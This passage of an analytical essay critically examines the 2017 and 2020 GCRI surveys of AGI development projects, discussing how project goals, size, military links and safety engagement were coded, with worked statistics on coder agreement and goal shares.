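Nine of the 72 projects have identifiable military connections. Two have none: the Human Brain Project, whose European funding restricts it to civil purposes, and AERA, an Icelandic project that rejects military work. The survey could not determine whether the other 61 have any. It suggests that many of them probably don't, but the total may be higher than nine.

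Most of the nine projects are American university groups with grants from bodies such as the Office of Naval Research. Two have more practical military links. Cycorp, the company behind Cyc, received a $25 million contract to analyse terrorism, and a company that grew out of Soar advertises military applications. The two projects at the Chinese Academy of Sciences are included because they have worked with China's Academy of Military Medical Sciences.

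The report gives the number of projects with military connections in 2017 as ten but names only nine. The missing project is almost certainly Cyc. Three of the projects named for 2017 had become inactive by 2020, and the two Chinese projects had gained military connections, which brings the ten down to the nine reported for 2020. Cyc is the only one of those nine not otherwise accounted for. Its entry also cites a 2005 publication for the terrorism contract and marks no change since the 2017 survey. The omission is minor, but a reader who counted the names would conclude that the number had stayed at nine, when the report's figures show that it fell from ten.

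### How unequal the projects are

In 2020 the survey rated 30 projects as small, 23 as small-medium, 13 as medium, two as medium-large and four as large. The medium-large projects were Microsoft Research AI and Vicarious, a robotics company in California. The large ones were DeepMind, OpenAI, Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project.

The report gives these bands instead of exact staff numbers, so any estimate of how the workforce is divided needs assumptions. If each of the 68 projects below the top band were in the middle of its range (2.5 people for small, 10 for small-medium, 22.5 for medium and 40 for medium-large), together they would employ about 680 people. The top band has no upper limit, and Fitzgerald and colleagues say only that the largest projects had more than 100 full-time staff, so the table below uses three possible averages for the four large projects. It also shows the results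 if the other 68 were all at the bottom of their ranges (with one person in each small project) or all at the top.

| Average staff of the four largest | Their share if the others are at the bottom of their ranges | In the middle | At the top |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50% | 37% | 29% |
| 250 | 71% | 60% | 50% |
| 500 | 83% | 75% | 67% |

Under the middle assumption, the four largest projects, which are less than 6% of the total, would have half of the staff if they averaged about 170 people. The 30 small projects are 42% of the list but would have about 7% of the staff even if the four largest averaged only 100 people.

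These shares are illustrations, not measurements. The authors also considered funding, publications and other signs of size, so a project's staff count may fall outside its band. When an organisation also did other work, they tried to judge only its AGI work, which is why Microsoft's group of more than 100 researchers is not in the top band.

Under the same assumptions, the 25 projects that Baum missed in 2017 would have had about 150 staff between them. The updated set would have had roughly 1,100 staff in total if the four largest projects averaged 100 each. Baum found at most 64% of the projects, but they would have employed about 86% of the staff.

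## How a project's stated goals are classified

Of the seven attributes in the GCRI surveys, goals left the most room for interpretation. Fitzgerald and colleagues define a project's stated goal as what its members hope to accomplish with their AGI, or what they intend to program the AGI to pursue. Under this definition, a project could receive two codes if, for example, a scientist built AGI out of curiosity but programmed it to help people.

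This seems to have happened with LIDA, a model of the mind at the University of Memphis. LIDA's website is mostly about academic research, which explains one of its codes, "intellectualist". Its other code, "humanitarian", comes from a paper arguing that robots need ethics "to constrain them to actions beneficial to humans". Someone could hold that view about how a machine should behave whatever their reason for building it.

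### The categories

The 2020 survey has six categories of goal and a seventh code for projects without a clear one:

- Animal welfare: the project is building AGI to benefit nonhuman animals.
- Ecocentrism: to benefit natural ecosystems.
- Humanitarianism: to benefit humanity as a whole, which includes solving general problems such as poverty and disease.
- Intellectualism: to achieve AGI as an intellectual feat, or to use it for intellectual ends such as understanding the mind.
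- Profit: to make money for the people building it.
- Transhumanism: to benefit advanced beings, biological or mechanical, possibly including the AGI itself.
- Unspecified: the sources did not give the authors enough to make a judgment.

Five of the six goals specify a beneficiary, while intellectualism specifies something to achieve, so it combines easily with the others. A project can have several goal codes, but the survey gives each project exactly one safety code. The goal codes do not record how strongly a project holds a goal. Fitzgerald and colleagues call the humanitarianism of Blue Brain, the mouse brain simulation, "more muted" than that of other projects, but they code it the same way.

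The survey would give the same code, transhumanism, to projects whose aims have very different consequences for people. According to its literature review, Goertzel and another AGI researcher, Hugo de Garis, both argue that AGI should benefit the cosmos and not only humanity. Goertzel wants existing humans to decide for themselves whether to continue in the new world, while de Garis suggests that AGI might be worth creating even if it eliminated them.

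The authors had also expected to find two goals that earlier writers had discussed, building AGI for military advantage and for the personal benefit of its builders, but no project in the survey stated either. The classification has no category for benefiting customers or a single country, so the authors had to put such statements in another category or ignore them.

### What counts as evidence

Fitzgerald and colleagues accept only explicit statements of a project's goals and disregard the surrounding context. For example, they do not give a company the profit code just for being a company, though most of the companies on the list presumably want to make money. The statement must also come from the project or its team, preferably from a leader, and not from a related body such as a parent company.

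Baum's 2017 survey was less strict than the 2020 survey about attributing the goals of related bodies to a project. The difference affects Maluuba, the Montréal company that Microsoft bought. Microsoft is a founding member of the Partnership on AI to Benefit People & Society, which has humanitarian aims, but the 2020 survey does not attribute those aims to Maluuba.

Each entry in the survey's appendix gives the evidence for its codes, often as a quotation. These six show the rules at work:

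| Project | Evidence | Goals coded |
|---|---|---|
| Human Brain Project | Wants brain simulation to "reduce the need for animal experiments" and help study diseases; lists "understanding cognition" as a theme | Animal welfare, humanitarian, intellectualist |
| ACT-R | Website describes academic research only | Intellectualist |
| AIXI | Leader's book says human-level AI is worth pursuing "to reap the benefits" | Humanitarian |
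| AIBrain | "grand aim to augment human intelligence with AI" | Intellectualist |
| AGI Laboratory | "uplifting humanity through the digital transformation, collective superintelligence, and governance"; papers on nonbiological minds | Humanitarian, transhumanist |
| DeepMind | "helping humanity tackle some of its greatest challenges, from climate change" to healthcare | Humanitarian |

The Human Brain Project is the easiest to classify because a separate phrase supports each of its three codes. Classifying the other projects takes more argument.

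### Goals inferred from silence and from asides

The reason given for ACT-R's code is that the main description on its website has "no mention of broader impacts". This relies partly on what the website leaves out, which seems to conflict with the rule of accepting only explicit statements. The code is still reasonable because ACT-R is a theory of how people think, so describing the research also describes an intellectual aim. A stricter coder could argue that describing research does not explain why anyone wants an AGI, and choose "unspecified".

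AIXI is coded as humanitarian only, based on a passing remark. It is a mathematical scheme for searching through possible algorithms to find the most intelligent one, and its inventor, Marcus Hutter, proved that it would succeed if it had infinite computing power. In *Universal Artificial Intelligence*, a mostly theoretical book, Hutter remarks that human-level AI would have enormous implications for society and is worth pursuing for the benefits. The remark meets the rules because it is explicit and Hutter leads the project, but it is a general comment on the value of human-level AI. AIXI's content would suggest an intellectualist code as well. Its absence would probably surprise a reader who knew AIXI's work, but it follows from ignoring context.

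It is harder to decide when wanting to build AGI is itself an intellectual goal. The team behind OpenNARS, the open-source version of Pei Wang's reasoning system, writes: "The ultimate goal of this research is to build a thinking machine." The founder of AGI Brain, a small Iranian project, wants to build "a thinking machine that can perform any intellectual task" that a human can. The survey codes NARS as intellectualist but AGI Brain as "unspecified". The difference is defensible because Wang's group also wants its machine to follow the same principles as the human mind, which is a scientific aim. But the definition of intellectualism includes the feat of building AGI, and on that reading both projects qualify.

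NARS belongs to a university and AGI Brain does not, so the setting may have influenced the coders despite the rule about context. Optimizing Mind, a San Francisco company, wants to connect neuroscience with computer science to make AI that thinks like a human. Its goals are classified as "unspecified", though the same aim would sound like an intellectual goal coming from a professor. ANSNA, an offshoot of NARS at the same university, is one counterexample. Its creator describes combining the most valuable insights from several theories of the mind, but its goals are also classified as "unspecified".

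One of the survey's main findings is that academic projects tend to have intellectual goals. If the coders read the same words as more intellectual when they came from a university, part of that pattern would come from the coding. New coders could check for this by classifying the quotations with names and institutions removed.

### People, nature and new kinds of beings

The survey codes AIBrain, a Californian company that began in Seoul, as intellectualist because the company wants to augment human intelligence. This can be defended on the grounds that improving people's thinking is an intellectual end. But the survey codes Cyc as humanitarian, though its owners make much the same promise, writing that with AI "we can stretch our human intelligence to do amazing things". They also write that AI "makes us humans better", which puts more stress on the people who benefit. Even so, a second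 coder could easily give both projects the same code, or add transhumanism, since enhancing human abilities is a common transhumanist aim.

AGI Laboratory, a small American company, is coded as both humanitarian and transhumanist. The humanitarian code is straightforward. For the transhumanist code, the entry cites a paper on whether humans and "non-biological human counterparts" could have identical neural substrates, another on the ethical treatment of sentient AGI, and the founding of a group called IAmTranshuman by the company's chief research scientist, David Kelley. Together these are persuasive evidence of the company's outlook, but none is an explicit statement that it is building AGI to benefit such beings. The coding is more cautious for Omega, a Turkish project whose goals are listed as unspecified even though its founder helped start a Facebook group called Scientific Transhumanism.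 OpenCog's goals are also listed as unspecified, although its leader, Goertzel, has advocated a cosmic purpose for AGI in other writing. AGI Laboratory was probably coded differently because of its research papers.

The coding of Sigma, a cognitive architecture at the University of Southern California, departs further from the rule. In a 2013 interview, Sigma's leader, Paul Rosenbloom, spoke of taking the ethical high ground even if "we are eventually superseded". The entry says that he "hints at transhumanist views" and codes the project as transhumanist. It also says that he hints in the same interview at being dismissive of safety concerns, but it codes Sigma's engagement on safety as "unspecified". His comments on safety were more mixed, which may explain the caution. But the rule requires explicit statements, so neither hint should have been enough to assign a code.

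Some projects received the transhumanist code because of what they want to build, even though they don't say who would benefit. Brain2Bot, the short-lived Nevada company, wanted AGI with the "intuition and emotion of a real living being", and its only code is transhumanist. Sanctuary AI in Canada wants to build synthetic humans "indistinguishable from us physically, cognitively and emotionally", but its codes are humanitarian and intellectualist. Brain2Bot also said its machines would be companions and "not just tools", which suggests some regard for them as beings. Sanctuary AI wants its robots to do most economically valuable work. That aim is a plausible reason for not giving it the transhumanist code, but an odd basis for the humanitarian code, since it could just as easily be a commercial aim.

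The boundary between humanitarian and ecocentric goals is also hard to draw. For example, DeepMind has expressed interest in climate change, which someone could want to limit for the sake of people, ecosystems, or both. Fitzgerald and colleagues classified this goal as humanitarian because DeepMind's researchers had mentioned climate change as one of humanity's challenges, but they acknowledge that an ecocentric aim is also plausible. The rule against using context seems to cover only outside facts, such as whether the speaker works for a company. The rest of a sentence is part of the statement itself, so on this reading the classification follows the rule.

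### A partner's ethics policy

AERA, the Icelandic project, is classified as humanitarian and intellectualist. Most of the evidence comes from the ethics policy of the Icelandic Institute for Intelligent Machines, which AERA's leader, Kristinn Thórisson, links to from a personal website. The policy commits the institute to advancing scientific understanding and applying it "for the benefit and betterment of humankind". But the entry lists the institute as a project partner, and the rules exclude statements by related entities.

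The best defence of using the institute's policy to classify AERA is that the policy is effectively Thórisson's own. Thórisson belongs to both the institute and Reykjavik University, and the entry elsewhere attributes the policy's criticism of military AI to Thórisson personally. A formal partner is also closer to a project than a parent company with many other businesses. However, the policy covers the institute's research in general and doesn't specify the purpose of AERA's AGI. Without the policy, AERA would probably keep the intellectualist code, because Thórisson separately writes of wanting to understand the mind, but the humanitarian code would have little support.

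AERA's policy also mentions the betterment of "life on Earth". The authors considered coding it as ecocentric but decided against it because everything else in the text is about people or knowledge. Yet they coded Susaro, an American company, as both ecocentric and humanitarian for wanting to advance "human and planetary welfare". Susaro's phrase names the planet as one of two aims, alongside people, while AERA's policy mentions life on Earth at the end of a list, and whether that difference justifies different codes is a matter of taste.

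### When selling AGI counts as profit

AGi3 is a company in Los Angeles that Peter Voss founded in 2013 with the "goal of developing and commercializing" AGI. Its goals are coded as profit and humanitarian, the latter because Voss had predicted in an interview that AGI would solve many of humanity's problems. The Apollo Program for AGI belongs to the company Montréal AI, whose leader, Vincent Boucher, describes it as "developing and commercializing the most significant technology ever created". Its goals are coded as humanitarian and intellectualist, but not profit.

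The argument for AGi3's profit code is that Voss's company names commercialisation as its goal, and companies sell things to make money. For the Apollo Program, Boucher was arguably describing what the parent company does, while its website states what it wants to achieve: solving "planetary-scale challenges" and making scientific discoveries. A coder who looks only for explicit goals can therefore use the website and ignore Boucher's statement. The coder can't ignore it on the grounds that it was about the parent company and not the project, because the entry's other goals come from the parent company's website.

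This distinction is real, but it depends on small differences in wording, and the survey does not apply it consistently. The other two projects it classifies under profit are Curious AI in Finland, which offers "immediate savings over existing IT systems and processes", and Xephor Solutions in Austria, which wants to "help our customers to become innovation leaders". Both statements are about customers' gains, but the survey's definition of profit requires gains for the builders. Profit may have been the closest category available. The survey classifies the goal of Cognitive Science & Solutions as unspecified, although its founders write about their own income when they say there is "no shortage of opportunities for CogSciSol to monetize our technology". One argument for that classification is that seeing an opportunity is different from having a goal.

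The number of projects coded for profit therefore depends heavily on the rule. Three projects have the code, but probably none would if it required an explicit wish to make money for the builders. If any clear commercial orientation were enough, at least ten would have it, including the Apollo Program, Cognitive Science & Solutions, and five projects where Fitzgerald and colleagues themselves saw signs of such an orientation (DeepBrainz, Graphen, Intelligent Artifacts, New Sapience and NNAISENSE).

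A project's goal can be classified as humanitarian on little evidence. The survey classified Graphen's goal as humanitarian because the company strives to advance AI and use it to "make an impact in real life". The survey classified the goals of Mind Simulation, a Russian laboratory, as unspecified, although its founders want to achieve AGI and apply it as widely as possible in various fields. Neither statement mentions a benefit to humanity.

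### What changed between the surveys

Fitzgerald and colleagues say in their summary of the 2020 report that it characterises projects "more precisely" than the first survey did. Their changes to the earlier codes give some idea of how stable the classification is. Eight of the 46 changed entries concern goals, and only partner countries (12) and size (ten) changed more often.

| Project | Goals coded in 2017 | Goals coded in 2020 |
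|---|---|---|
| AIXI | Unspecified | Humanitarian |
| Cyc | Unspecified | Humanitarian |
| Sigma | Intellectualist | Intellectualist, transhumanist |
| Microsoft Research AI | Humanitarian, intellectualist | Intellectualist |
| NARS | Humanitarian, intellectualist | Intellectualist |
| NNAISENSE | Intellectualist, profit | Intellectualist |
| Maluuba | Intellectualist, profit | Intellectualist |
| Uber AI Labs | Humanitarian | Unspecified |

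According to the report, four of these eight changes reflect changes in the projects, two come from the stricter rule about related bodies, and two correct errors or oversights. The corrections are almost certainly those to AIXI and Sigma, because the new evidence for both is older than the 2017 survey and a stricter rule can't add a goal.

Eight projects are 18% of Baum's original 45, and the four whose codes changed because of the coders and not the projects are 9%. The 9% probably understates how much two independent readers would disagree, because Baum was an author of both surveys and the team started from the existing codes. People who review an earlier judgment tend to leave it alone unless they notice a problem. The first survey missed the aside by AIXI's leader, and both surveys may have missed similar remarks by other project leaders.

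### How to measure agreement between coders

The usual way to test a coding scheme is to have two people apply it separately to the same material and compare the results. The 2020 report describes no such test and gives no measure of agreement, so readers can't tell how reliable its coding of goals is. It does reasonably warn that this coding is "especially interpretative" and that the results should be treated more loosely than those for the other attributes, because many projects do not state their goals prominently or in philosophically neat terms.

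A common measure is Cohen's kappa, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen. It corrects for the fact that two coders will sometimes agree by luck. As an invented example, suppose two people read the evidence for 20 projects and decide whether each has a humanitarian goal:

| | Second coder: yes | Second coder: no |
|---|---|---|
| First coder: yes | 9 | 3 |
| First coder: no | 1 | 7 |

They agree on 16 of the 20 projects, or 80%. But the first coder answers yes 60% of the time and the second 50%. If they answered at random in those proportions, they would both say yes in 0.6 × 0.5 = 30% of cases and both say no in 0.4 × 0.5 = 20%, so they would agree half the time by chance. The formula is

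κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

which here gives (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. These two coders achieved 60% of the possible improvement over chance.

Because a project can have several goals, the GCRI survey would need a separate kappa for each category. Kappa's correction for chance agreement matters most for rare goals. Suppose each coder finds two projects with a profit goal among the 20, but only one project is on both lists. They agree on 18 projects, or 90%, mainly because they both answer no for nearly every project. Chance agreement is 82%, so kappa is only about 0.44. Kappa would be 1 if they had picked the same two projects and slightly below 0 if they had picked none in common. With so few cases, kappa is unreliable, and listing and discussing the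 disagreements would be more informative.

Low agreement between coders (a low kappa) on the survey's goals would show that the written rules leave too many cases unclear. The rules could then be tightened, for instance by specifying whether a plan to sell AGI counts as a profit goal. A high kappa would show that different people can apply the rules in the same way, but the codes could still be wrong, since two coders can share a misreading.

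A full test would also have each coder search for statements independently before classifying them. Two people who read the same quotation from Hutter's book might well agree on its code, but the 2017 survey listed AIXI's goal as unspecified even though the book already existed. Anyone can easily run a partial test by recoding the quotations in the appendix, but Fitzgerald and colleagues did not cite everything they read.

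Coders can disagree about individual projects and still reach similar totals. In the first invented example, the coders differ on four projects but count 12 and ten humanitarian projects, because some of their differences cancel out. Totals for the common goals could therefore be fairly steady even if many individual codes are open to dispute. In a category with only three projects, however, a single disputed code could change the total by a third.

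## Which goals the projects stated

Fitzgerald and colleagues found that 38 of the 72 projects active in 2020 had a humanitarian goal, meaning they said they wanted their AGI to benefit humanity. Twenty-six had an intellectualist goal, such as advancing knowledge.

| Stated goal | Projects | Share of all 72 | Share of the 54 that stated a goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanitarian | 38 | 53% | 70% |
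| Intellectualist | 26 | 36% | 48% |
| Transhumanist | 5 | 7% | 9% |
| Profit | 3 | 4% | 6% |
| Ecocentric | 3 | 4% | 6% |
| Animal welfare | 3 | 4% | 6% |
| Unspecified | 18 | 25% | – |

The first column adds up to 96 because a project can have several goals. The goals of 18 projects were unspecified. The other 54 projects stated 78 goals in total. Of those 54 projects, 35 stated one goal, 16 stated two, one stated three and two stated four.

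Humanitarian goals were stated by 53% of all projects and 70% of those that stated any goal. The 70% figure would hold for the whole field only if the 18 projects with unspecified goals had humanitarian goals at the same rate as the others. The true share would be 53% if none of the 18 had a humanitarian goal and 78% if all of them did. Thirteen of the 18 are in the smallest size band, and many of them have published very little.

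Among projects that stated a goal, about 70% stated humanitarian goals, both for projects rated medium or larger and for smaller ones. When projects with no stated goal are included, the share is 63% for the larger projects (12 of 19) and 49% for the smaller ones (26 of 53), largely because the larger projects were more likely to state a goal.

### Two main goals and a few rare ones

Of the 54 projects that stated a goal, 50 had a humanitarian goal, an intellectualist goal or both, and 14 of these had both. GoodAI in Prague, for example, wants AGI "to help humanity and understand the universe", and the Russian company True Brain Computing hopes to find treatments for brain diseases and explain consciousness. Fitzgerald and colleagues call this a loose consensus and think it could make cooperation easier.

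The four exceptions are Curious AI and Xephor Solutions, whose goals were coded only as profit, and Brain2Bot and NDEYSS, whose goals were coded only as transhumanist. NDEYSS is a small GitHub project whose goal is to create "an entire race of beings" living in robots or a virtual world, and eventually to copy human minds into machines.

The counts for the rarer goals depend heavily on two projects. SingularityNET, Goertzel's decentralised market for AI programs, stated four goals, and so did Fairy Tale Artificial General Intelligence Solutions, a small Irish project. Without them, animal welfare would have only one project, the Human Brain Project, and ecocentrism would also have only one.

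### Companies and universities

Goals differ by type of institution. The table combines private and publicly traded companies, and counts Soar as both academic and corporate.

| Institution | Projects | Humanitarian | Intellectualist | Unspecified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | 45 | 26 (58%) | 11 (24%) | 12 (27%) |
| Academic | 15 | 6 (40%) | 12 (80%) | 2 (13%) |
| Neither | 13 | 6 (46%) | 4 (31%) | 4 (31%) |

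Fitzgerald and colleagues conclude that companies tend to state humanitarian goals and academic projects intellectual ones. The evidence is much stronger for academic projects than for companies. Academic projects state intellectual goals at more than three times the rate companies do, and their rate would still be much higher (80% against 51%) if all 12 companies with unspecified goals had intellectual ones. The coders may have tended to read universities' statements as more scholarly, but that is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

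Humanitarian goals were only 18 percentage points more common among corporate projects (58%) than academic ones (40%). If two more academic projects had mentioned a benefit to humanity, the academic rate would have been 53%. The corporate figure also includes OpenAI and SingularityNET, which were purely nonprofit in the 2017 survey. Both later added companies.

Eight of the nine projects with military connections stated intellectualist goals. The exception, Cyc, stated only humanitarian goals. Six of the eight are at universities, and the other two, at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, are also largely academic. Fitzgerald and colleagues infer that the goals come from the projects and their host institutions rather than from the militaries that fund or work with them.

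That inference is plausible, since six of the nine academic projects without known military connections also stated intellectualist goals. But military agencies choose which projects to fund, and an agency looking for basic research would naturally pick groups that describe their work in scientific terms. A project's stated goal also reveals little about what the agency hopes to do with the results.

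### From 2017 to 2020

Baum found more intellectualist projects than humanitarian ones in 2017, and the 2020 survey found the reverse. The updated 2017 set, which adds the projects that the first survey missed, also has more humanitarian projects than intellectualist ones, so the difference between the surveys need not reflect a change in what developers wanted.

| Stated goal | Original 2017 list (45) | Updated 2017 set (70) | 2020 (72) |
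|---|---|---|---|
| Humanitarian | 19 (42%) | 33 (47%) | 38 (53%) |
| Intellectualist | 23 (51%) | 28 (40%) | 26 (36%) |
| Transhumanist | 2 (4%) | 3 (4%) | 5 (7%) |
| Profit | 1 (2%) | 4 (6%) | 3 (4%) |
| Ecocentric | 3 (7%) | 4 (6%) | 3 (4%) |
| Animal welfare | 2 (4%) | 3 (4%) | 3 (4%) |
| Unspecified | 10 (22%) | 17 (24%) | 18 (25%) |

The first two columns differ because a wider search added 25 projects, of which 14 stated humanitarian goals and only five stated intellectualist ones. The difference between the last two columns reflects the passage of time. The wider search therefore accounts for about half of the rise in the humanitarian share and about three quarters of the fall in the intellectualist share.

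Most of these changes depend on a few projects. The humanitarian share would have stayed at 47% in 2020 if four fewer projects had stated humanitarian goals, and the intellectualist share would have stayed at 40% if three more had stated intellectualist goals. The effect of searching on the humanitarian share also depends on three or four projects. Some of the codes rest on weak evidence. For example, Prome, an American company founded in 2011, has the humanitarian code because its founder wrote "we want to push humanity forward" in a blog post.

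The fall in the intellectualist share that came from searching for more projects is better supported. To keep the share at 51%, about 13 of the 25 added projects would have needed intellectualist goals, eight more than had them. But the added projects were generally small, so the fall may be weak evidence of where most of the work was going.

### Why the humanitarian share can rise without anyone changing their mind

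Suppose there are ten academic projects, four of them humanitarian, and ten companies, six of them humanitarian. The humanitarian share is 50%. Then five academic projects close, including two humanitarian ones, and five companies start, three of them humanitarian. The share is now 11 out of 20, or 55%, although no surviving project has changed its goals.

Something similar happened between 2017 and 2020. The report does not break down the change in goals, but its totals and individual entries imply these figures:

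| Source of change, 2017–2020 | Humanitarian | Intellectualist |
|---|---|---|
| 13 projects stopped | −2 | −6 |
| 15 projects started | +8 | +4 |
| Continuing projects changed their stated goals | −1 | 0 |
| Net change | +5 | −2 |

Among the continuing projects, Cyc gained a humanitarian goal and two others lost theirs, which reduced the humanitarian total by one. The whole increase therefore came from turnover. New projects added humanitarian goals, and closures removed few, because only two of the 13 projects that stopped had stated them.

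Fitzgerald and colleagues say that the increase in humanitarian projects since the first survey comes mainly from private companies, and 16 of the 21 newly listed humanitarian projects are companies. Companies also grew from 38% of the original 2017 list to 63% of the 2020 list, but this explains little of the rise in the humanitarian share. If companies and other projects had stated humanitarian goals at their 2020 rates in 2017, the humanitarian share of the original list would have been about 50%, not 42%. On this rough estimate, the growing proportion of companies explains only about three of the 11 percentage points by which the humanitarian share rose, and about half of the 15-point fall in the intellectualist share.

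In the 2020 survey, 17 of the 33 projects carried over from the first survey (52%) stated humanitarian goals, almost the same as the 54% among the 39 newly listed projects. The main difference between the two groups is in intellectualist goals, which describe AGI as a scientific pursuit. 52% of the carried-over projects stated such goals, but only 23% of the new ones did.

### Engagement on safety

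Fitzgerald and colleagues classified 18 projects as active on safety, 12 as moderate (they acknowledged the issue but had no dedicated efforts to address it) and four as dismissive. They could not classify the other 38 from the available sources. Some of those may work on safety privately, so the count of active projects could be too low.

| Goals stated | Projects | Active | Moderate | Active or moderate |
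|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanitarian only | 20 | 7 | 4 | 11 (55%) |
| Intellectualist only | 11 | 3 | 1 | 4 (36%) |
| Both, with or without others | 14 | 4 | 1 | 5 (36%) |
| Any other combination | 9 | 2 | 1 | 3 (33%) |
| Unspecified | 18 | 2 | 5 | 7 (39%) |

Purely humanitarian projects were more often engaged on safety (active or moderate) than purely intellectualist ones, but this is weak evidence that goals and engagement are linked. If they were unrelated, a gap at least this large in the same direction would arise by chance about 27% of the time (Fisher's exact test). The gap is also smaller, at 35% against 27%, if only projects active on safety are counted.

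Three of the four projects that dismiss the risks of AGI have humanitarian goals. One is HTM, a design for AI modelled on the human neocortex. Its leader, Jeff Hawkins, has written that humanity's survival may depend on building truly intelligent machines, and does not see them as "posing any threat to humanity". These views are consistent, and together they give a reason to build AGI quickly. Cerenaut Research in Australia is dismissive in a narrower sense, because it worries about the harm AI is already doing and thinks that talk of distant catastrophes distracts from that harm.

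The safety codes also group very different attitudes together. The founder of Binary Neurons Network, a Russian project, writes that AI is "certainly unsafe" and that people's only hope is its pity. The founder of Monad, an American company, thinks nobody needs to worry about safety if they build AGI properly. Both projects count as moderate under the survey's rules. Susaro counts as active because it promises an unprecedented degree of safety, although its leader calls a whole class of AGI doomsday scenarios "logically incoherent".

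Some active projects had done research on the problem. The group behind LIDA, for example, published a paper on how hard it is to define human ethics precisely enough to program. The evidence for Cognitive Science & Solutions, an American company, is much weaker, consisting of its description of its AI as trustworthy, explainable, reliable and repeatable. Mauhn, a Belgian company that says it focuses on ethics and safety, received only the moderate code. The total of 18 therefore does not show how many projects had safety research programmes.

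Engagement changed little between the surveys. The share of projects with active or moderate engagement was 38% in the original 2017 list, 39% in the updated set and 42% in 2020. The share with active engagement was 29%, 23% and 25%, so the overall increase came from projects with moderate engagement, which acknowledged the issue without working on it.

### The three clusters

Baum reported in 2017 that academic projects tended to state the goal of advancing knowledge, while companies tended to state humanitarian goals and were more likely to be active on safety. In their summary of the 2020 survey, Fitzgerald and colleagues keep these two groups and add a third, of small private companies that have a range of goals and are not active on safety.

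They do not give the size of each cluster, but readers can work it out by counting the individual entries. In the table, "engaged" again means active or moderate, and "small" includes companies with up to about 15 full-time staff.

| Cluster | Projects | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Companies with humanitarian goals, engaged on safety | 15 | DeepMind, OpenAI, GoodAI |
| Academic projects with intellectualist goals, not engaged | 7 | ACT-R, Soar, Blue Brain |
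| Small private companies, not engaged | 17 | HTM, Prome, Xephor Solutions |
| Outside all three | 33 | NARS, OpenCog, Microsoft Research AI |

The corporate humanitarian cluster has the most support. Of the 26 companies with humanitarian goals, 15 (58%) were engaged on safety, compared with five of the other 19 (26%). Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in this direction only about 4% of the time, but that figure overstates the evidence because someone noticed the pattern after looking through seven attributes. A company that publishes a lot also gives coders more chances to find both a goal and a remark about safety, which could create part of the link. Only nine of the 15 companies were active, although the summary describes the whole cluster as active.

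The academic cluster is much weaker, because five of the 12 academic projects with intellectualist goals were active on safety, which leaves only seven in the cluster. Four of those seven are American projects with military connections, a subgroup Baum had already noticed in 2017.

Fitzgerald and colleagues conclude that academic projects remain relatively inattentive to safety, but their own codes for 2020 undermine this. Five of the 15 academic projects (33%) were active on safety, compared with ten of the 45 companies (22%). With moderate projects included, the rates are almost equal, at 40% and 44%. One of the five, Leabra, is coded as active in its entry but as moderate in the introduction to the appendix. Counting it as moderate would reduce the academic rate to 27%, still above that of companies. With only 15 academic projects, each one shifts the percentage by nearly seven points,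 so these figures can't show that academics are more careful than companies.

The small companies have the least in common. Eight of the 17 stated humanitarian goals, five have unspecified goals, and four have intellectualist, transhumanist or profit goals. Fifteen of them are new to the 2020 survey, so this cluster emerged largely because that survey included searches of Crunchbase and GitHub. Three of the 17 dismissed safety concerns, and the other 14 had no identifiable position on them. A company with a few staff and a short website may simply not have written about the subject.

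## How far published goals can be trusted

Even without being dishonest, a project can mislead readers about its goals by leaving one out, wording it too loosely to guide any decision, choosing it to suit an audience, or changing it later. Fitzgerald and colleagues warn that some projects may present "a responsible, ethical front" while pursuing their own interests. Conversely, they acknowledge that many projects may have humanitarian goals and safety concerns but have never published anything about them.

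### Profit, the goal companies rarely state

Only three of the 72 projects active in 2020 stated profit as a goal, although 45 were based at least partly in companies. Any estimate of how many sought profit therefore depends on how one interprets the other projects not mentioning it.

| How to read the evidence | Projects with a profit goal | Share of 72 |
|---|---|---|
| Count only explicit statements | 3 | 4% |
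| Add companies with a clear commercial orientation | at least 10 | at least 14% |
| Count every company that does not reject profit | 43 | 60% |
| Count every company, whatever it says | 45 | 63% |

Fitzgerald and colleagues name three corporate projects that reject profit (GoodAI, Vicarious and WILLIAM). But WILLIAM belongs to a nonprofit in Odessa, according to its own entry, so it was not among the 45, and subtracting all three to get 42, or 58%, would be a mistake.

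The three rejections of profit also differ from one another. GoodAI says that building AGI is "not about making money". WILLIAM's founders object on practical grounds, because they think chasing short-term profit would slow down long-term work on AGI. Vicarious, a robotics company in California, reportedly chose an unusual legal form so it could put social benefit ahead of profit, but it had also raised tens of millions of dollars from investors, some of whom presumably wanted a return.

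The low figure is too low for most purposes. A company has to earn money or keep attracting investors, so profit at least constrains what it can do, whatever its founders want. But 60% would overestimate the share of projects that pursue AGI mainly to get rich. SingularityNET, for example, describes profit as a way to pay for AI "for global good", and the same may well be true of other projects.

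Projects are most likely to omit goals that would sound bad, such as seeking military advantage or personal benefit for their builders. No project in the survey stated either goal, but that is very weak evidence that nobody holds them.

Projects have less reason to hide a humanitarian goal, but they may not bother to mention it. The range of 53% to 78% for humanitarian goals allows for this only among the 18 projects with no stated goal. Another 16 stated some other goal but no humanitarian one, and a few of those may have stopped mentioning it. Baum coded both NARS and Microsoft Research AI as humanitarian in 2017, but neither has that code in 2020. If all 16 could also have unstated humanitarian goals, the upper limit is 100%.

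### Humanitarian goals that rule nothing out

The lower limit of 53% has a different weakness, because it depends on every humanitarian code being justified. Graphen and Prome, for example, each have the code because of one vague sentence. Without those two codes, 36 projects would have humanitarian goals, exactly half of the list. CommAI, a Facebook project, has the code mainly because it aims to build agents that are useful to people in their daily endeavours, an aim shared by the makers of many ordinary products. If CommAI lost the code as well, humanitarian projects would be a minority. The survey's headline finding that "more than half" of projects state such goals therefore depends on how a few vague phrases are interpreted.

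A goal can guide a project only if it rules out something the project might otherwise do. Some of the humanitarian statements are specific enough for this. New Sapience, an American company, wants a society in which the necessities of life are virtually or literally free. That is ambitious, but people could tell if it happened. By contrast, DeepBrainz aims for "a better tomorrow for everyone, everywhere", and almost nothing it might do would conflict with that.

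Vague wording can also hide disagreement. Fitzgerald and colleagues point out that one humanitarian project might seek prosperity while another seeks freedom or happiness. Their own entries contain sharper conflicts than that:

- Susaro wants to advance human welfare "without making humans redundant". Sanctuary AI wants robots that can do most economically valuable work by themselves.
- ORBAI, an American company, wants an AGI that will guide people and make fair decisions for them, because people have failed to do so for millennia. New Sapience wants AGIs to be "reliable servants".

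All four have the humanitarian code. Someone who agreed with Susaro could reasonably regard Sanctuary AI's success as a disaster.

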